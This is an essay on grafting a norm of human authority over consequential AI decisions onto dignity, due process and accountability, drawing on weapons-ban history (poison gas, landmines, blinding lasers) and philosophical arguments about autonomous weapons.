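# Attaching a norm of human authority over AI to human dignity, due process and accountability

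## What grafting a norm means, and the norm to be grafted

In the study of international relations, grafting means attaching a new norm to one that people already accept, in the hope that the new norm will gain some of that acceptance. The political scientist Richard Price named the practice in *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998), an article on the campaign against landmines, whose organisers had likened mines to poison gas.

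Computers now make or shape decisions about who gets a welfare payment, a visa or a loan, and in war about where a weapon strikes. Some lawyers, campaigners and governments want a norm that decisions this important stay with humans. The norm has little history of its own, because until recently only humans could make such decisions. Its advocates therefore try to graft it onto older commitments, above all human dignity, due process and accountability. Whether that helps them, and which of the three helps most, depends first on what a norm is and how norms spread.

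### Norms and how they spread

A norm is a shared standard of proper behaviour for a given kind of actor, such as states, officials or firms. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, the starting point for most later work, Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) stress that a norm carries a sense of "ought". People who break one meet disapproval and feel they must explain themselves, and their explanations are the best evidence that the norm exists. When American officials explained why they still needed landmines in Korea, they showed that they recognised a norm against mines, because otherwise they would have had nothing to justify.

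Announcing a norm does not create one, because a norm exists only when some relevant group holds the belief behind it, as Martha Finnemore points out in a 2017 piece on cybersecurity for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. *Constructing Norms for Global Cybersecurity* (Hollis and Finnemore, 2017) lists four ingredients of a norm: an identity (the group the norm addresses), a behaviour (what the group must or must not do), propriety (the ground on which people call the behaviour right or wrong) and a collective expectation. By that list, the norm of human authority over AI seems only partly formed. It addresses a wide group that includes states, officials and firms, its advocates still disagree about the behaviour, and the collective expectation is patchy. Grafting it onto an older norm can supply propriety, because the older norm already has a ground, such as law, religion, culture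 or professional standards.

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a norm into three stages. In the first, emergence, norm entrepreneurs (people or groups who campaign for a new norm) try to persuade a critical mass of states. A norm rarely reaches this tipping point before about a third of states have adopted it. In the second stage, the cascade, other states follow quickly, often with no campaign at home, because their leaders want to conform, look legitimate and win esteem. In the last, internalization, people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it. Women's suffrage, for example, took from the Seneca Falls convention of 1848, an early American meeting on women's rights, until 1930 to be adopted by twenty states, but some forty-eight more adopted it in the next twenty years. Many norms never reach the tipping point, including temperance, which had a powerful campaign with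 many of the same organisers as the suffrage movement.

If grafting saves time, it should save it in that long first stage, where the work is persuasion.

*Norms and Norm Contestation* (Orchard and Wiener 2023) criticizes the life-cycle model for treating a norm's meaning as fixed once institutions adopt it. People go on arguing about what norms mean, and sometimes they don't know they disagree until a case comes up. In 2008 Myanmar's government restricted foreign aid after a cyclone, and the French foreign minister, Bernard Kouchner, proposed that the UN Security Council invoke the responsibility to protect, a doctrine on protecting populations whose own governments fail them. Most others thought the doctrine did not reach that far. Kouchner made the proposal in good faith, as French governments had understood human protection more broadly since the 1980s. The same could happen with any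 host, meaning an established norm to which campaigners attach a new one. Two audiences can both accept "dignity", for example, and only later discover that they understand it differently.

### Grafting and the ideas close to it

Price defines grafting as a mix of inherited meaning and deliberate persuasion. Campaigners do not choose what the older norm already means to people, but they do have to convince people that a new case belongs under it. An older norm does not extend to new cases until somebody argues that it should, and campaigners without one to draw on have only their own argument.

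Amitav Acharya, in *How Ideas Spread* (2004), defines grafting more narrowly, as associating a new norm with an older one in the same issue area that makes a similar prohibition or injunction. These two conditions are demanding for a norm about machines. A good host norm would have to concern decisions about people and require something close to a human decider.

Four other terms cover neighbouring ground, and writers often run them together with grafting.

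Framing is the broadest term. Finnemore and Sikkink use it for the way norm entrepreneurs name, interpret and dramatize an issue, or even create one. A frame doesn't have to build on an older norm. Calling an autonomous weapon a "killer robot" is framing, while arguing that the weapon breaks a rule armies already accept is grafting.

Finnemore and Sikkink use the heading "adjacency claims" for arguments that link a new norm to existing ones. The term describes the relationship between the norms, and grafting is the act of creating it. Their example of female genital cutting shows that a new norm can also be associated with existing ones in ways its advocates do not want. Opponents of the practice made little progress while people called it "female circumcision", because the name linked it to male circumcision, which many societies value. The campaign gained followers after activists switched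 to "mutilation" and presented the practice as a form of violence against women.

The idea of pedigree comes from law. In *Fairness in International Law and Institutions*, the international lawyer Thomas Franck asks why states obey rules that nobody can force on them. Part of his answer is that cues such as ritual and pedigree signal that a rule belongs to the basic order of things. An ambassador's credentials work this way, and so does a rule's age. Franck compares old rules to the beams of an old house, which people hesitate to remove in case the structure comes down. Campaigners use grafting for rules that lack a pedigree.

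Acharya objects that outsiders usually do the framing and grafting, and that neither idea explains how the older norm reshapes the new one. In localization, Acharya's own concept, local actors take a foreign norm, prune it and rebuild it until it fits their own beliefs. Acharya's case is the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which faced two imported proposals in the 1990s. One was a European idea of "common security" that its Asian advocates recast as "cooperative security". The members could fit it around their existing beliefs, and it led ASEAN to formalise security talks among them and to anchor a new security institution for the wider region. The other, "flexible engagement", would have loosened the members' rule against interfering in one another's affairs. It would have required them to give up some of those beliefs, and it produced only a few weak policy instruments.

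Diplomats in Geneva may graft human authority over AI onto an established norm, but that pairing may not gain acceptance in Jakarta or Nairobi. Lawyers and officials there will choose for themselves which established norm to attach it to, or adopt only the part they can use.

### Why attachment might speed a norm

The case for grafting has three steps, and they are separable, so a graft can succeed at one and fail at the next.

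An advocate of a wholly new norm has to persuade the audience of a principle and then show that the case at hand falls under it. An advocate who grafts the new norm onto a host norm has only the second task, because the audience already accepts the principle. Finnemore and Sikkink cite the economist Robert Sugden, who argued that the conventions most open to analogy are the best able to spread. Acharya cites similar work by Jeffrey Checkel, who holds that international norms spread faster where they match norms that a country's own history has produced.

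An accepted norm usually also has institutions that support it, such as courts, inspectors, complaints procedures, and professions that train their members to respect it. Finnemore and Sikkink explain that these institutions settle what counts as a violation, which is often disputed, and give those who uphold the norm a procedure for coordinating their disapproval. Building new institutions is slow, and institutional scholars whom Acharya quotes hold that it is easier to adapt an existing one than to create one. For example, a court that already hears complaints about unfair decisions can hear one about an unfair decision by a computer without a new treaty.

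The last step shifts the burden of proof to the new norm's opponents. Orchard and Wiener use Alan Bloomfield's term "antipreneurs" for people who defend the existing state of affairs against a new norm. Antipreneurs have the easier job because they can criticize a proposal without offering one of their own. A successful graft removes that advantage. If people come to see the new norm as an application of an old one, its opponents must explain why the old norm should not apply in this case. That is hard to do under Franck's notion of coherence, which requires a legitimate rule to treat like cases alike and any exception to rest on a general principle.

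Franck's account of the Tehran embassy crisis shows how much protection an old norm can give. After Iranian militants seized American diplomats in 1979, Iran pointed to earlier American help for the Shah's secret police. Neither the UN Security Council nor the International Court of Justice was willing even to weigh that grievance against diplomatic immunity. But diplomatic immunity is very old, and it plainly covered the diplomats in Tehran. It is much less certain that a new norm would get anything like the same protection from being associated with an old one.

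The evidence that grafting helps a norm succeed is thinner than the argument's popularity suggests. Finnemore and Sikkink put it forward as one hypothesis among several about which norms succeed. Acharya observes that scholars of norms have tended to seek out cases of fundamental change, so failed grafts have been studied less. He does recount a useful contrast from Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink. The campaign against foot-binding in China succeeded as part of a national reform movement that already wanted to improve the position of women, while attempts in the 1930s to ban female circumcision in Kenya failed because nationalists there considered the practice part of their identity. This contrast fits the claim that attachment helps, but it fits equally well with the explanation that campaigns succeed where powerful local movements want them to.

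Opponents of the norm can also use grafting. Someone who wants machines to decide can appeal to the old and respected principle of treating like cases alike, arguing that a computer applies the same rule whatever the day or hour.

### The norm to be grafted

The proposed norm, called the human-authority norm from here on, requires humans, not machines, to make consequential decisions about people. A decision is consequential if it seriously affects someone's life, liberty, livelihood or legal position, so the norm covers refusing asylum but not recommending a film.

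*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) had already applied the theory of norms to AI, considering a norm against using language models, the systems behind chatbots, for covert propaganda. It concluded that such a norm would probably need entrepreneurs, and identified possible ones among the AI researchers who had signed an open letter condemning GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from an offensive message board. The paper also distinguishes a norm's prescription (what to do or not do) from its parameters (the situations in which it applies). In the human-authority norm, the word "consequential" loosely sets the parameters. The prescription is less settled than the one-sentence statement suggests, because people who say that humans should stay in charge mean at least three different things by it.

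Take a computer system that flags a family's housing benefit for withdrawal.

In the strictest version, *a human makes each decision*. The payment continues until a caseworker looks at the file and decides to stop it. The computer may produce a recommendation, but the recommendation has no effect by itself.

In a looser version of the norm, *a human can review the decision*. The computer stops the payment, and the family may ask for a review by a person who has the power to restore it. This protects the family only if they know about the review and ask for it. Organisations develop much of this version before any legislature addresses it. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) describes how questions of delegation and accountability lead organisations to develop procedures for interpreting and contesting an AI system's recommendations.

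In the loosest version, *a human answers for the decision*. An identifiable official must explain why the payment stopped and face the consequences if it should not have, but no one has to look at the file before or after the decision.

Meeting one of these demands does not guarantee the others. For example, a caseworker might decide every file in an office that allows no appeal, and a minister might answer to parliament for a million decisions that no human saw. Some laws also contain a deeming provision, which treats a computer's output as the decision of a named official. Such a law satisfies the strictest version on paper, although no human has decided anything. So it is worth asking which version a government means when it promises that humans remain in control.

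### Three possible hosts

Human dignity is the equal worth of every person, which forbids treating anyone as a mere object. The classic source is Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), which holds that things have a price but persons have a dignity, and that one must never treat a person merely as a means. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights included the idea in its first article in 1948. If hospital staff photograph an unconscious patient for a joke, most people would say they have wronged the patient, even though the patient feels nothing and may never find out. Philosophers dispute whether dignity also requires that a human decide.

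Due process is fair procedure before an adverse decision: notice, reasons, an unbiased decider and a chance to be heard. English-speaking lawyers usually trace it to Magna Carta (1215), in which King John promised not to imprison or dispossess a free man except by the lawful judgment of his equals or by the law of the land. For machines, the most important part is the right to be heard, which lets a person put their case to whoever decides. In 1723 an English court ordered Cambridge University to restore the degrees it had taken from the scholar Richard Bentley without a hearing, and one of the judges famously remarked that even God had heard Adam before passing sentence. A head teacher who listens to a pupil's side of the story before deciding whether to expel them follows the same rule.

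Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain a decision and face consequences for it. They must be identifiable because, as John Stuart Mill argued in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), there is no responsibility when nobody knows who is responsible. In parliamentary systems, the best-known form of accountability is ministerial responsibility, the constitutional rule that a minister answers to parliament for what the department does. If someone's passport never arrives, they can complain to their member of parliament, who can question the minister. The minister has to reply, even if they knew nothing about the case beforehand.

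### Five questions for each host

None of the scholars above offers a test for choosing between hosts. The five questions below were written for this comparison, and each covers a point where a graft could fail.

1. Does it imply a human decider? This is Acharya's condition that the older norm make a similar demand. If a machine could satisfy the host norm completely, people can go on accepting the host while they reject the graft. The answer may also differ between the three versions of the human-authority norm.

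2. How widely is it accepted? A tipping point of about a third of states favours a host that is at home in many legal and political traditions. Agreement on the word is not enough, as the dispute over Myanmar showed.

3. Who enforces it? The gain from ready-made institutions is real only if some court, parliament or inspectorate already acts on breaches of the host norm, and has the power to act when the breach involves a machine.

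4. Does it still hold when the machine decides better? An objection that rests on the machine's mistakes loses force as the mistakes become rarer. A host norm that would still count against an accurate machine gives the human-authority norm a longer life, though it also asks people to accept some worse decisions for its sake.

5. Which decisions does it cover? Franck argues that a clear rule is harder to evade than a vague one, and gives an example from the 1980s, when Nicaragua took the United States to the International Court of Justice over, among other things, the mining of its harbours. The United States had reserved the right to keep "domestic" matters away from the court and to judge for itself which matters were domestic. Its lawyers left that defence unused, since they would have had to tell fifteen judges that Nicaragua's harbours were a domestic American concern. A host norm with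 an equally plain reach would make it hard for an official to reclassify a serious decision as a minor one.

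## Historical case studies: poison gas, landmines and blinding lasers

Most of the evidence for grafting comes from campaigns against weapons. Price developed the idea from the bans on poison gas and landmines, and later campaigners copied the method. The claim that grafting speeds up a norm is also fairly easy to check for weapons, because treaties have dates and diplomats leave records. If the claim is true, a weapon that closely resembles something already forbidden should be banned sooner than one that does not, and the records should show that some officials changed their position because of the resemblance.

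### Poison gas

Lawyers condemned poison in war long before anyone could fire it from a gun. In 1758 the Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel argued that it made war deadlier without helping either side. Another explanation for the rule against poison is that it served kings, whose rivals often killed them by poisoning their food. When the first Hague peace conference met in 1899 to write down laws of war, the delegates adopted an article against poison without controversy and with hardly any discussion, according to Price's *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo* (1995).

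The same conference adopted a declaration against shells whose only purpose was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases, though nobody had yet developed one. The declaration came from a subcommission working on limits to explosives, which suggests that the delegates were not simply extending the rule against poison. Some people also found gas disgusting for reasons unrelated to poison. During the Crimean War, the British had rejected a plan to send choking smoke from ships on the ground that no honourable combatant could use it. This fits Price's judgement that the link to poison strengthened the ban on gas but did not create it.

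The American delegation refused to accept the declaration. Alfred Mahan, a naval officer and strategist, pointed out that people had once called firearms and torpedoes cruel too. He saw no logic in sparing soldiers from gas when a torpedo could drown hundreds of sailors at night. His argument treated gas as one more new weapon, so he did not have to defend poison. Still, one member of the American commission noticed "a certain disposition" among others to treat the American view as odious. Price takes this as a tentative sign of a norm.

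The declaration did not prevent the use of gas in the First World War. In April 1915 German troops released chlorine from cylinders near Ypres, and Germany's defenders argued that the declaration covered only shells. Britain and France soon used gas too. All three countries had accepted the article against poison and continued to accept it while their armies used gas.

In the Geneva Protocol of 1925, states renounced the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases", which brought the word "poisonous" into the rule. But in a 2013 post for the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Price gives the fear of gas attacks on cities from the air as a key reason for the ban. Most governments attached reservations that released them from the protocol towards any state that broke it, so in practice they promised only not to use gas first.

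Luck also helped the norm against gas. Germany and the Allies did not use gas against each other on the battlefields of the Second World War, and their restraint later became an argument for the norm. At a US Senate hearing in 1990 on Iraq's use of gas, someone remarked that even Hitler had not used chemical weapons, though nobody present knew why Germany had held back.

States did not agree to give up possessing chemical weapons, and to admit inspectors, until the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. This full ban came ninety-four years after the first declaration, even though the norm against gas had one of the oldest and least disputed host norms available. That counts against the claim that grafting saves time.

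The association with poison may have done more to help the norm survive violations. In the 1980s governments largely ignored Iraq's gas attacks, continuing an older habit of tolerating gas outside the industrialised world. But the use of gas in Syria in 2013 caused an outcry, both sides denied responsibility, and Syria joined the convention, leaving only six states outside it. Other weapons had already killed about 100,000 people in the Syrian war, and Price observes that no country had been contemplating intervention. Price does not think gas is necessarily a worse way to die, but people put it in a category of its own, and arguments about which weapon kills more people do little to change that.

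### Landmines

Landmines had no comparable history of prohibition. Critics called them barbarous and cowardly when armies began to lay them in the nineteenth century, but this objection faded. For most of the twentieth century, armies regarded mines as legal, effective and mainly defensive. *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (Rosert and Sauer, 2020) describes how campaigners changed that view in the 1990s.

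The campaigners against landmines appealed to the principle of distinction, the rule in the law of war that attackers must distinguish fighters from civilians. A mine explodes under whoever steps on it, possibly decades after the war has ended. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and two human rights groups, Asia Watch and Physicians for Human Rights, published reports with data from field hospitals, and photographs showed individual victims who had lost limbs. The campaign presented civilians as the most likely victims of mines, although there was some evidence against this.

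Campaigners also likened mines to weapons of mass destruction, particularly gas, arguing that mines threatened large numbers of people, killed indiscriminately and tended to escape the control of whoever laid them. The comparison spread well beyond the campaign. Boutros Boutros-Ghali, then the UN secretary-general, wanted to put mines in the same category as chemical and biological weapons, and a popular phrase for them was "weapons of mass destruction in slow motion".

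An argument based on distinction alone would probably have led to a weaker rule. If the objection to mines is that they harm soldiers and farmers alike, an army can offer to fence and map its minefields, or to use "smart" mines that deactivate themselves after a time. Governments did roughly this in 1996, when they revised the mines protocol of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty on weapons thought to be especially cruel or indiscriminate. The revised protocol treated smart mines more leniently than "dumb" ones. Few people would accept nerve gas with similar safeguards, so once campaigners had put mines in the same class as gas, a partial rule looked like a compromise over something that nobody should use at all.

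According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), members of the mine ban treaty undertake "never under any circumstances" to use, make, keep or transfer antipersonnel mines, and they may not attach reservations. The Chemical Weapons Convention opens with the same phrase.

Support for a total ban on anti-personnel mines grew from about thirty states to more than 120 in under two years. In October 1996 the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, ended a conference in Ottawa by inviting governments to return fourteen months later to sign a finished treaty. In December 1997, 122 countries did so. Support passed Finnemore and Sikkink's tipping point of about a third of states well within that period, so if grafting ever speeds up a norm's adoption, one would expect to see it here.

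### Cluster munitions and blinding lasers

Cluster munitions are bombs and shells that scatter many smaller ones over a wide area. Some of these fail to explode and lie in the ground until a child or a farmer disturbs them, so campaigners called cluster munitions "de facto landmines". States adopted a convention against them in 2008. MAG, a charity that clears mines, describes the convention as inspired by the mine ban. The mine ban had itself been attached to older norms, and within about a decade it was supporting a new one.

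The resemblance between cluster munitions and landmines also limited the ban. The Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts a weapon with fewer than ten submunitions if each is heavy, can detect and engage a single target, and will destroy or disable itself if it fails to go off. Such a weapon does not scatter explosives over a wide area or leave a minefield behind, so the comparison with landmines no longer fits. A ban based on machines' inability to discriminate is likely to prompt requests for a similar exemption once machines can discriminate.

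The ban on blinding lasers is attached to a different norm, the rule against unnecessary suffering, which protects soldiers. States had endorsed the idea in 1868, when they gave up small exploding bullets because these caused worse wounds than were needed to disable a soldier. Even so, when governments discussed laser weapons in the 1970s, they did not restrict them, partly because lasers seemed futuristic while napalm was already doing terrible damage.

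Sweden and Switzerland raised the issue again in 1986. Between 1989 and 1991 the ICRC held four meetings of experts on the technical, medical, psychological and legal aspects of blinding. Supporters of a ban faced the objection that blinding a soldier is better than killing one. They replied that a laser can destroy an eye beyond repair, that no prosthesis restores sight, and that most people can imagine blindness and dread it. The United States first opposed the ban but later became a leading supporter, and states adopted it as a CCW protocol in October 1995, before the weapons were in regular use.

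According to Rosert and Sauer, the ban on blinding lasers is the only weapons ban that states have negotiated inside the CCW, and it took less concerted campaigning than the mine ban did. It looks like the best case for grafting a new norm onto an older one, though states gave up little to get it. France and Germany wanted to outlaw blinding as a method of warfare, while Britain and the United States wanted to cover only weapons designed to blind people permanently, and the narrower version prevailed in a closed meeting. Armies kept their range-finding and bomb-guiding lasers, even though these might blind someone by accident. The older norm also cannot explain by itself why the second attempt at a ban succeeded, because it was already a century old when the first attempt failed. Between the two attempts, the technology had come closer to use, and the ICRC had collected medical evidence and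 pressed governments to act.

### Other explanations for the mine ban

Researchers usually study such cases by process tracing, which means following a case's causal steps through documents and interviews. For the mine ban, they would find out when the comparison with gas first appeared, which officials repeated it, and whether this was before or after their governments changed position. If officials only began to mention gas once their ministers had decided to sign, the comparison did not cause the decision. The best evidence that it did would be a private memo in which a minister gives the comparison as the reason for signing.

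Price's notes on chemical weapons cite German accounts written after the Second World War as evidence that legal restraints were one reason Germany gave these weapons low priority. These accounts support the view that treaties on gas had some effect, but they don't show whether the older rule on poison added anything.

Process tracing can establish that people used an argument at each step, and even that officials found it persuasive, but it cannot show what would have happened in 1997 without the comparison. Other causes were at work at the same time, and documents seldom show how much each contributed. Public statements are especially hard to use as evidence, because a minister who wants to sign for other reasons will still give the most respectable argument available.

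Price lists several of these other causes. The CCW's original mines protocol of 1980 had failed, which made it harder to argue for regulating mines instead of banning them. New studies found that mines had limited value in attack and made little difference to the outcome of conflicts. Governments emulated one another, and campaigners shamed the reluctant ones. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), a coalition that grew to more than a thousand organisations, published lists of which states supported a ban and which objected.

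Petrova (2019), in *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development*, disputes the importance of emulation and shaming, at least early on. Petrova argues that the first governments to back the mine and cluster munition bans wanted to lead and were praised by campaigners for doing so. On this account, opposition from the United States, Russia and China helped, presumably because it gave smaller states a chance to lead.

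The choice of forum may matter more than any of these. The CCW works by consensus, so a single determined state can block a proposal. By the time of the CCW review that ended in 1996, campaigners had casualty data, photographs and the comparison with gas, but they got only a weak protocol. A year and a half later, they won a total ban in the Ottawa talks with much the same arguments. There, a two-thirds majority could take decisions, only states that supported a ban had full voting rights, and Russia, China and India stayed away. The graft therefore explains why the ban was total better than why it was quick.

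### Weak grafts and failed ones

An obvious host norm was not enough to produce a treaty banning depleted uranium, a dense metal that armies use in armour-piercing shells. It is toxic and slightly radioactive, so campaigners could liken it both to poison and to nuclear weapons. Rosert and Sauer cite work by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, who found that new weapons issues tend to depend on two "gatekeepers", the ICRC and the campaign group Human Rights Watch. Both neglected depleted uranium. This is only a correlation, and the gatekeepers may have stayed away because scientists disagreed about how much harm the metal does.

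Incendiary weapons are a more troubling comparison, because opponents of napalm could appeal to the same norm as opponents of blinding lasers, the rule against unnecessary suffering. They also had images of burned Vietnamese children. Yet the CCW protocol adopted in 1980 restricts incendiary weapons without banning them. It is hard to argue that being burned is a milder injury than being blinded. Incendiary weapons more likely escaped a ban because armies used napalm a great deal, whereas they had barely begun to use lasers against people.

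Acharya's two Southeast Asian proposals come closer to a controlled comparison, since ASEAN considered both in the same decade. Regional think tanks supported cooperative security, and it suited the members' habit of informal consultation. It led to the ASEAN Regional Forum, which first met in 1994. Thailand's foreign minister, Surin Pitsuwan, proposed flexible engagement in 1998, after a coup in Cambodia and a financial crisis had shown how one country's troubles could spread to its neighbours. Only the Philippines backed it. The members settled for "enhanced interaction", under which individual governments could comment on a neighbour's affairs but ASEAN would not.

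The difference in burden explains the outcomes nearly as well as Acharya's point about existing beliefs, because governments had to put up with criticism from their neighbours under flexible engagement but only had to attend meetings under cooperative security. Still, the failure of flexible engagement is a useful warning for advocates of the human-authority norm, who need to know which established norms it would conflict with as well as which ones it could borrow from. For example, a government that has promised its citizens fast and uniform decisions may see a human decider as a threat to both speed and uniformity.

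None of these studies compares grafted with ungrafted norms across many cases. Acharya compares two proposals, and Rosert and Sauer compare two successful bans with the unfinished campaign against autonomous weapons. A proper test of speed would need a large number of proposed norms, including forgotten ones. Researchers would have to judge whether each was grafted onto an older norm, without knowing its outcome, and see how long each took. They might struggle to find enough ungrafted norms, because almost every campaigner compares a new wrong to an old one. It might be more practical to compare close grafts with loose ones.

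### How durable the mine ban has proved

The mine ban worked well for about a generation. Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026) reports that 94 member states have together destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and that 32 have finished clearing their land. The United States never joined, but it stopped using the mines that the treaty bans, apart from one incident in Afghanistan in 2002. *Landmine Monitor* (2025), the ICBL's annual report, counted 166 member states and only 31 states outside the treaty.

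By then the members closest to Russia were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. Ministers from Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended withdrawal in March 2025, and Finland's prime minister did the same in April. All five countries gave formal notice that summer (Abramson 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*), and a notice takes effect after six months. The Baltic states were out by the end of December 2025, Finland left early in 2026, and Poland left on 20 February 2026. No humanitarian disarmament treaty had lost so many members before. Lithuania also left the convention on cluster munitions.

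Ukraine could not withdraw, because the treaty does not let a country leave while it is at war. In July 2025 it announced it was suspending the treaty instead. The treaty does not allow that either, and the other members rejected the suspension when they met in Geneva that December. They also expressed "regret" over the five withdrawals. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, considered that wording too weak. In the same week the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, cancelled the restrictive 2022 US policy on mines. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to start producing mines again.

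Lebanon has joined the Mine Ban Treaty, which now has 162 members, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Mines and unexploded munitions killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, about 84% of them civilians. Landmine Monitor's latest report found new use of antipersonnel mines by Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, Iran and North Korea.

The withdrawals help to distinguish between the rival explanations for the ban. Mines are as dangerous to civilians as they were in 1997, and the departing governments cited the "security situation in our region" rather than new evidence about the harm mines do. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had changed their view of how much they needed the weapon. For these five states, the ban seems to have depended heavily on the belief that they could do without mines, which is close to one of Price's rival causes. Once they stopped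 believing this, the borrowed stigma was not enough to keep them in the treaty, although none of them proposed to bring back poison gas.

Other facts are more encouraging. The five departing states are a small share of the 166, and all five felt obliged to explain themselves. Finnemore and Sikkink would count this as a sign that those states still recognise the norm. Price argued after the attack in Syria that whether a violated norm survives depends on how others respond. In Geneva, some delegations acknowledged the departing states' security concerns, while others denied that any military use could justify the harm.

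### Dignity, due process and accountability as hosts

None of these bans was attached mainly to human dignity, due process or accountability, so they can inform the choice among the three only by analogy. Gas, mines and lasers fell under older rules because of what they do to people, whereas the human-authority norm is about who makes a decision. Due process and accountability are closer to that norm because they are also about decisions, but neither plainly requires a human to make them. Dignity needs a philosophical argument to support that requirement.

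Dignity may be a stronger basis for the norm when a machine decides better than a person would. The ban on blinding lasers applies even if the weapon hits exactly the intended soldier, because the objection is to the injury. Similarly, if being judged by a machine is wrong in itself, it is wrong even when the machine is accurate. Due process has some of the same advantage, because a person who never got a hearing has a complaint even if the decision was correct. Accountability also applies to correct decisions, but an official whose machine rarely makes mistakes will not often have to answer for anything serious.

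Wide acceptance of a host norm gives less protection than it seems to. Britain, France and Germany all accepted the rule against poison in 1915, but it did not stop them from using gas. Human dignity, due process and accountability could fail in the same way if officials praise them in general but decline to apply them to computers.

Due process and accountability look easier to enforce than the norms to which the weapons bans were attached. The Geneva Protocol had no inspectors, and members of the mine ban could do little more than express regret when countries withdrew. A court can cancel an unfair decision, and a parliament can at least make a minister explain one. Dignity has comparable force only where a constitution or treaty lets judges enforce it.

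The weapons cases also show how governments get around a rule by reclassifying what they do. Germany's defenders distinguished gas released from cylinders from gas fired in shells. The United States used riot-control agents and defoliants in Vietnam and maintained that this was not chemical warfare. An office that wants to avoid the human-authority norm can call a computer's output a score, a flag or a recommendation. Due process is the best basis for countering this tactic, because it applies to adverse decisions and lawyers have argued for centuries about what counts as one. It is much less certain what dignity covers. Accountability covers everything a department does, so it doesn't help identify the decisions that matter most.

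## Philosophical arguments: does any of the three norms require a human decider?

Someone can believe in human dignity, due process and accountability and still accept a computer deciding who gets a pension. To show that this is inconsistent, advocates of the human-authority norm need an argument that one of the three commitments requires a human decider. Philosophers and lawyers have offered several, at first mostly about weapons and later about courts and welfare offices.

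One invented case can test them all. A government office reviews 10,000 disability payments a year to check that claimants still qualify. Its officials get 6% of cases wrong. The office replaces them with a model that gets 2% wrong, which cuts mistakes from 600 a year to 200. The model stops payments to a woman with multiple sclerosis, an illness that often comes and goes. Her latest medical records date from a good month. She can complain that the model was wrong about her, but the officials were wrong more often, so she needs another reason to say that a human should have decided.

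### The object argument

The argument from dignity starts with Kant's rule that one must never treat a person merely as a means. Kant based the rule on autonomy, which he understood as the capacity to recognise universal moral principles and act on them. The word "merely" matters because everyone uses other people as means. A passenger uses a bus driver to get to work, which is acceptable as long as the driver has agreed to do the job.

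West Germany put dignity in the first article of its 1949 constitution, and in 1956 the lawyer Günter Dürig turned Kant's rule into a legal test. Under his "object formula", the state violates dignity when it reduces a person to an object, a mere means or a replaceable quantity. The Federal Constitutional Court adopted the formula, though it has admitted that people are often objects of the law, because they must obey it whether or not it suits them.

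Applied to machines, the argument goes like this:

1. Nobody may treat a person as a mere object.
2. Anyone who settles a grave matter about a person without considering that person as an individual treats them as a mere object.
3. A machine cannot consider anyone as an individual, because it only processes data about them.
4. Therefore nobody may leave grave decisions about people to a machine.

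The best-known version is about weapons. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who had reported to the UN on unlawful killings, asks whether machines can choose targets properly and, separately, whether they should. He argues that they should not, even if they hit only lawful targets. In his view, such a weapon reduces people to the ones and zeros of its code and kills whoever is in range. He compares it with a mandatory death sentence. A legislature that orders death for everyone who meets certain criteria decides to kill people it knows nothing about, and the judge cannot ask whether this particular person should die. The programmers of an autonomous weapon also decide in advance and in the abstract.

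The comparison with mandatory sentencing does not quite support a rule about machines, because humans write, pass and carry out the mandatory sentence. It is wrong because nobody considers the particular case, and a human can fail to do that just as a machine can.

Heyns reports that Peter Asaro, a philosopher and a leader of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, holds that the law of war lets people kill only after a human has deliberated. In his view, commanders who have not deliberated have no authority to kill, so they cannot delegate it to a machine. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, describes Asaro's further argument that people deserve a valid reason before they lose their lives. Asaro thinks a calculation cannot replace human review, partly because people, unlike software, can develop new moral values.

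Rosert and Sauer find such arguments strong enough to advise campaigners to put dignity first. Other writers doubt that the word is clear enough for that purpose. Ariadna Pop, a philosopher and Swiss diplomat, complained on the ICRC's law and policy blog that opponents of autonomous weapons use dignity to end debate without explaining how the weapons violate it. Pop considers two accounts of dignity. On the first, dignity rests on people's capacity to make their own choices. Killing people destroys that capacity, but a rifle does so as thoroughly as a robot. The second, from the philosopher Jeremy Waldron, treats dignity as a high rank that once belonged to nobles and now belongs to everyone. Being killed by something of lower rank might then be an insult, but so would being killed by a virus, which Pop finds hard to believe. This last objection seems weak, because the insult would come from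 the person who sent the weapon, and ordinarily nobody sends a virus.

A concept can also be usable even if it is unclear in some cases. Kahn (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, takes dignity to be a high moral status that restricts how others may treat us. That definition is enough to condemn torture and slavery.

A more damaging objection is that bombing and bureaucracy also treat people without regard for them as individuals. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher argued in 2016 that people under bombardment are in much the same position whether or not there is a pilot overhead. In *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2019), the computer scientist Amanda Sharkey accepts that autonomous weapons violate dignity in several ways, but finds that other weapons and technologies do too. Sharkey therefore advises opponents of autonomous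 weapons not to rely on dignity alone. Saxon points out that the law of war has never required soldiers to give reasons to the people they kill, and that civilians who die in a lawful attack are unlikely to know the reasoning behind it.

An official who stops a claimant's payments by working down a checklist also fails to consider the claimant as an individual. If that alone violates dignity, much of modern government violates it, even where it uses no computers.

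Heyns replies that a person facing a human enemy can at least hope the enemy will hold fire. In December 1943 the German pilot Franz Stigler came across a badly damaged Allied bomber and escorted it to safety, although shooting it down would have qualified him for a medal. Heyns counts two barriers to killing in war. The attack must be lawful, and a human must think it warranted in that particular case. A fully autonomous weapon leaves only the legal barrier.

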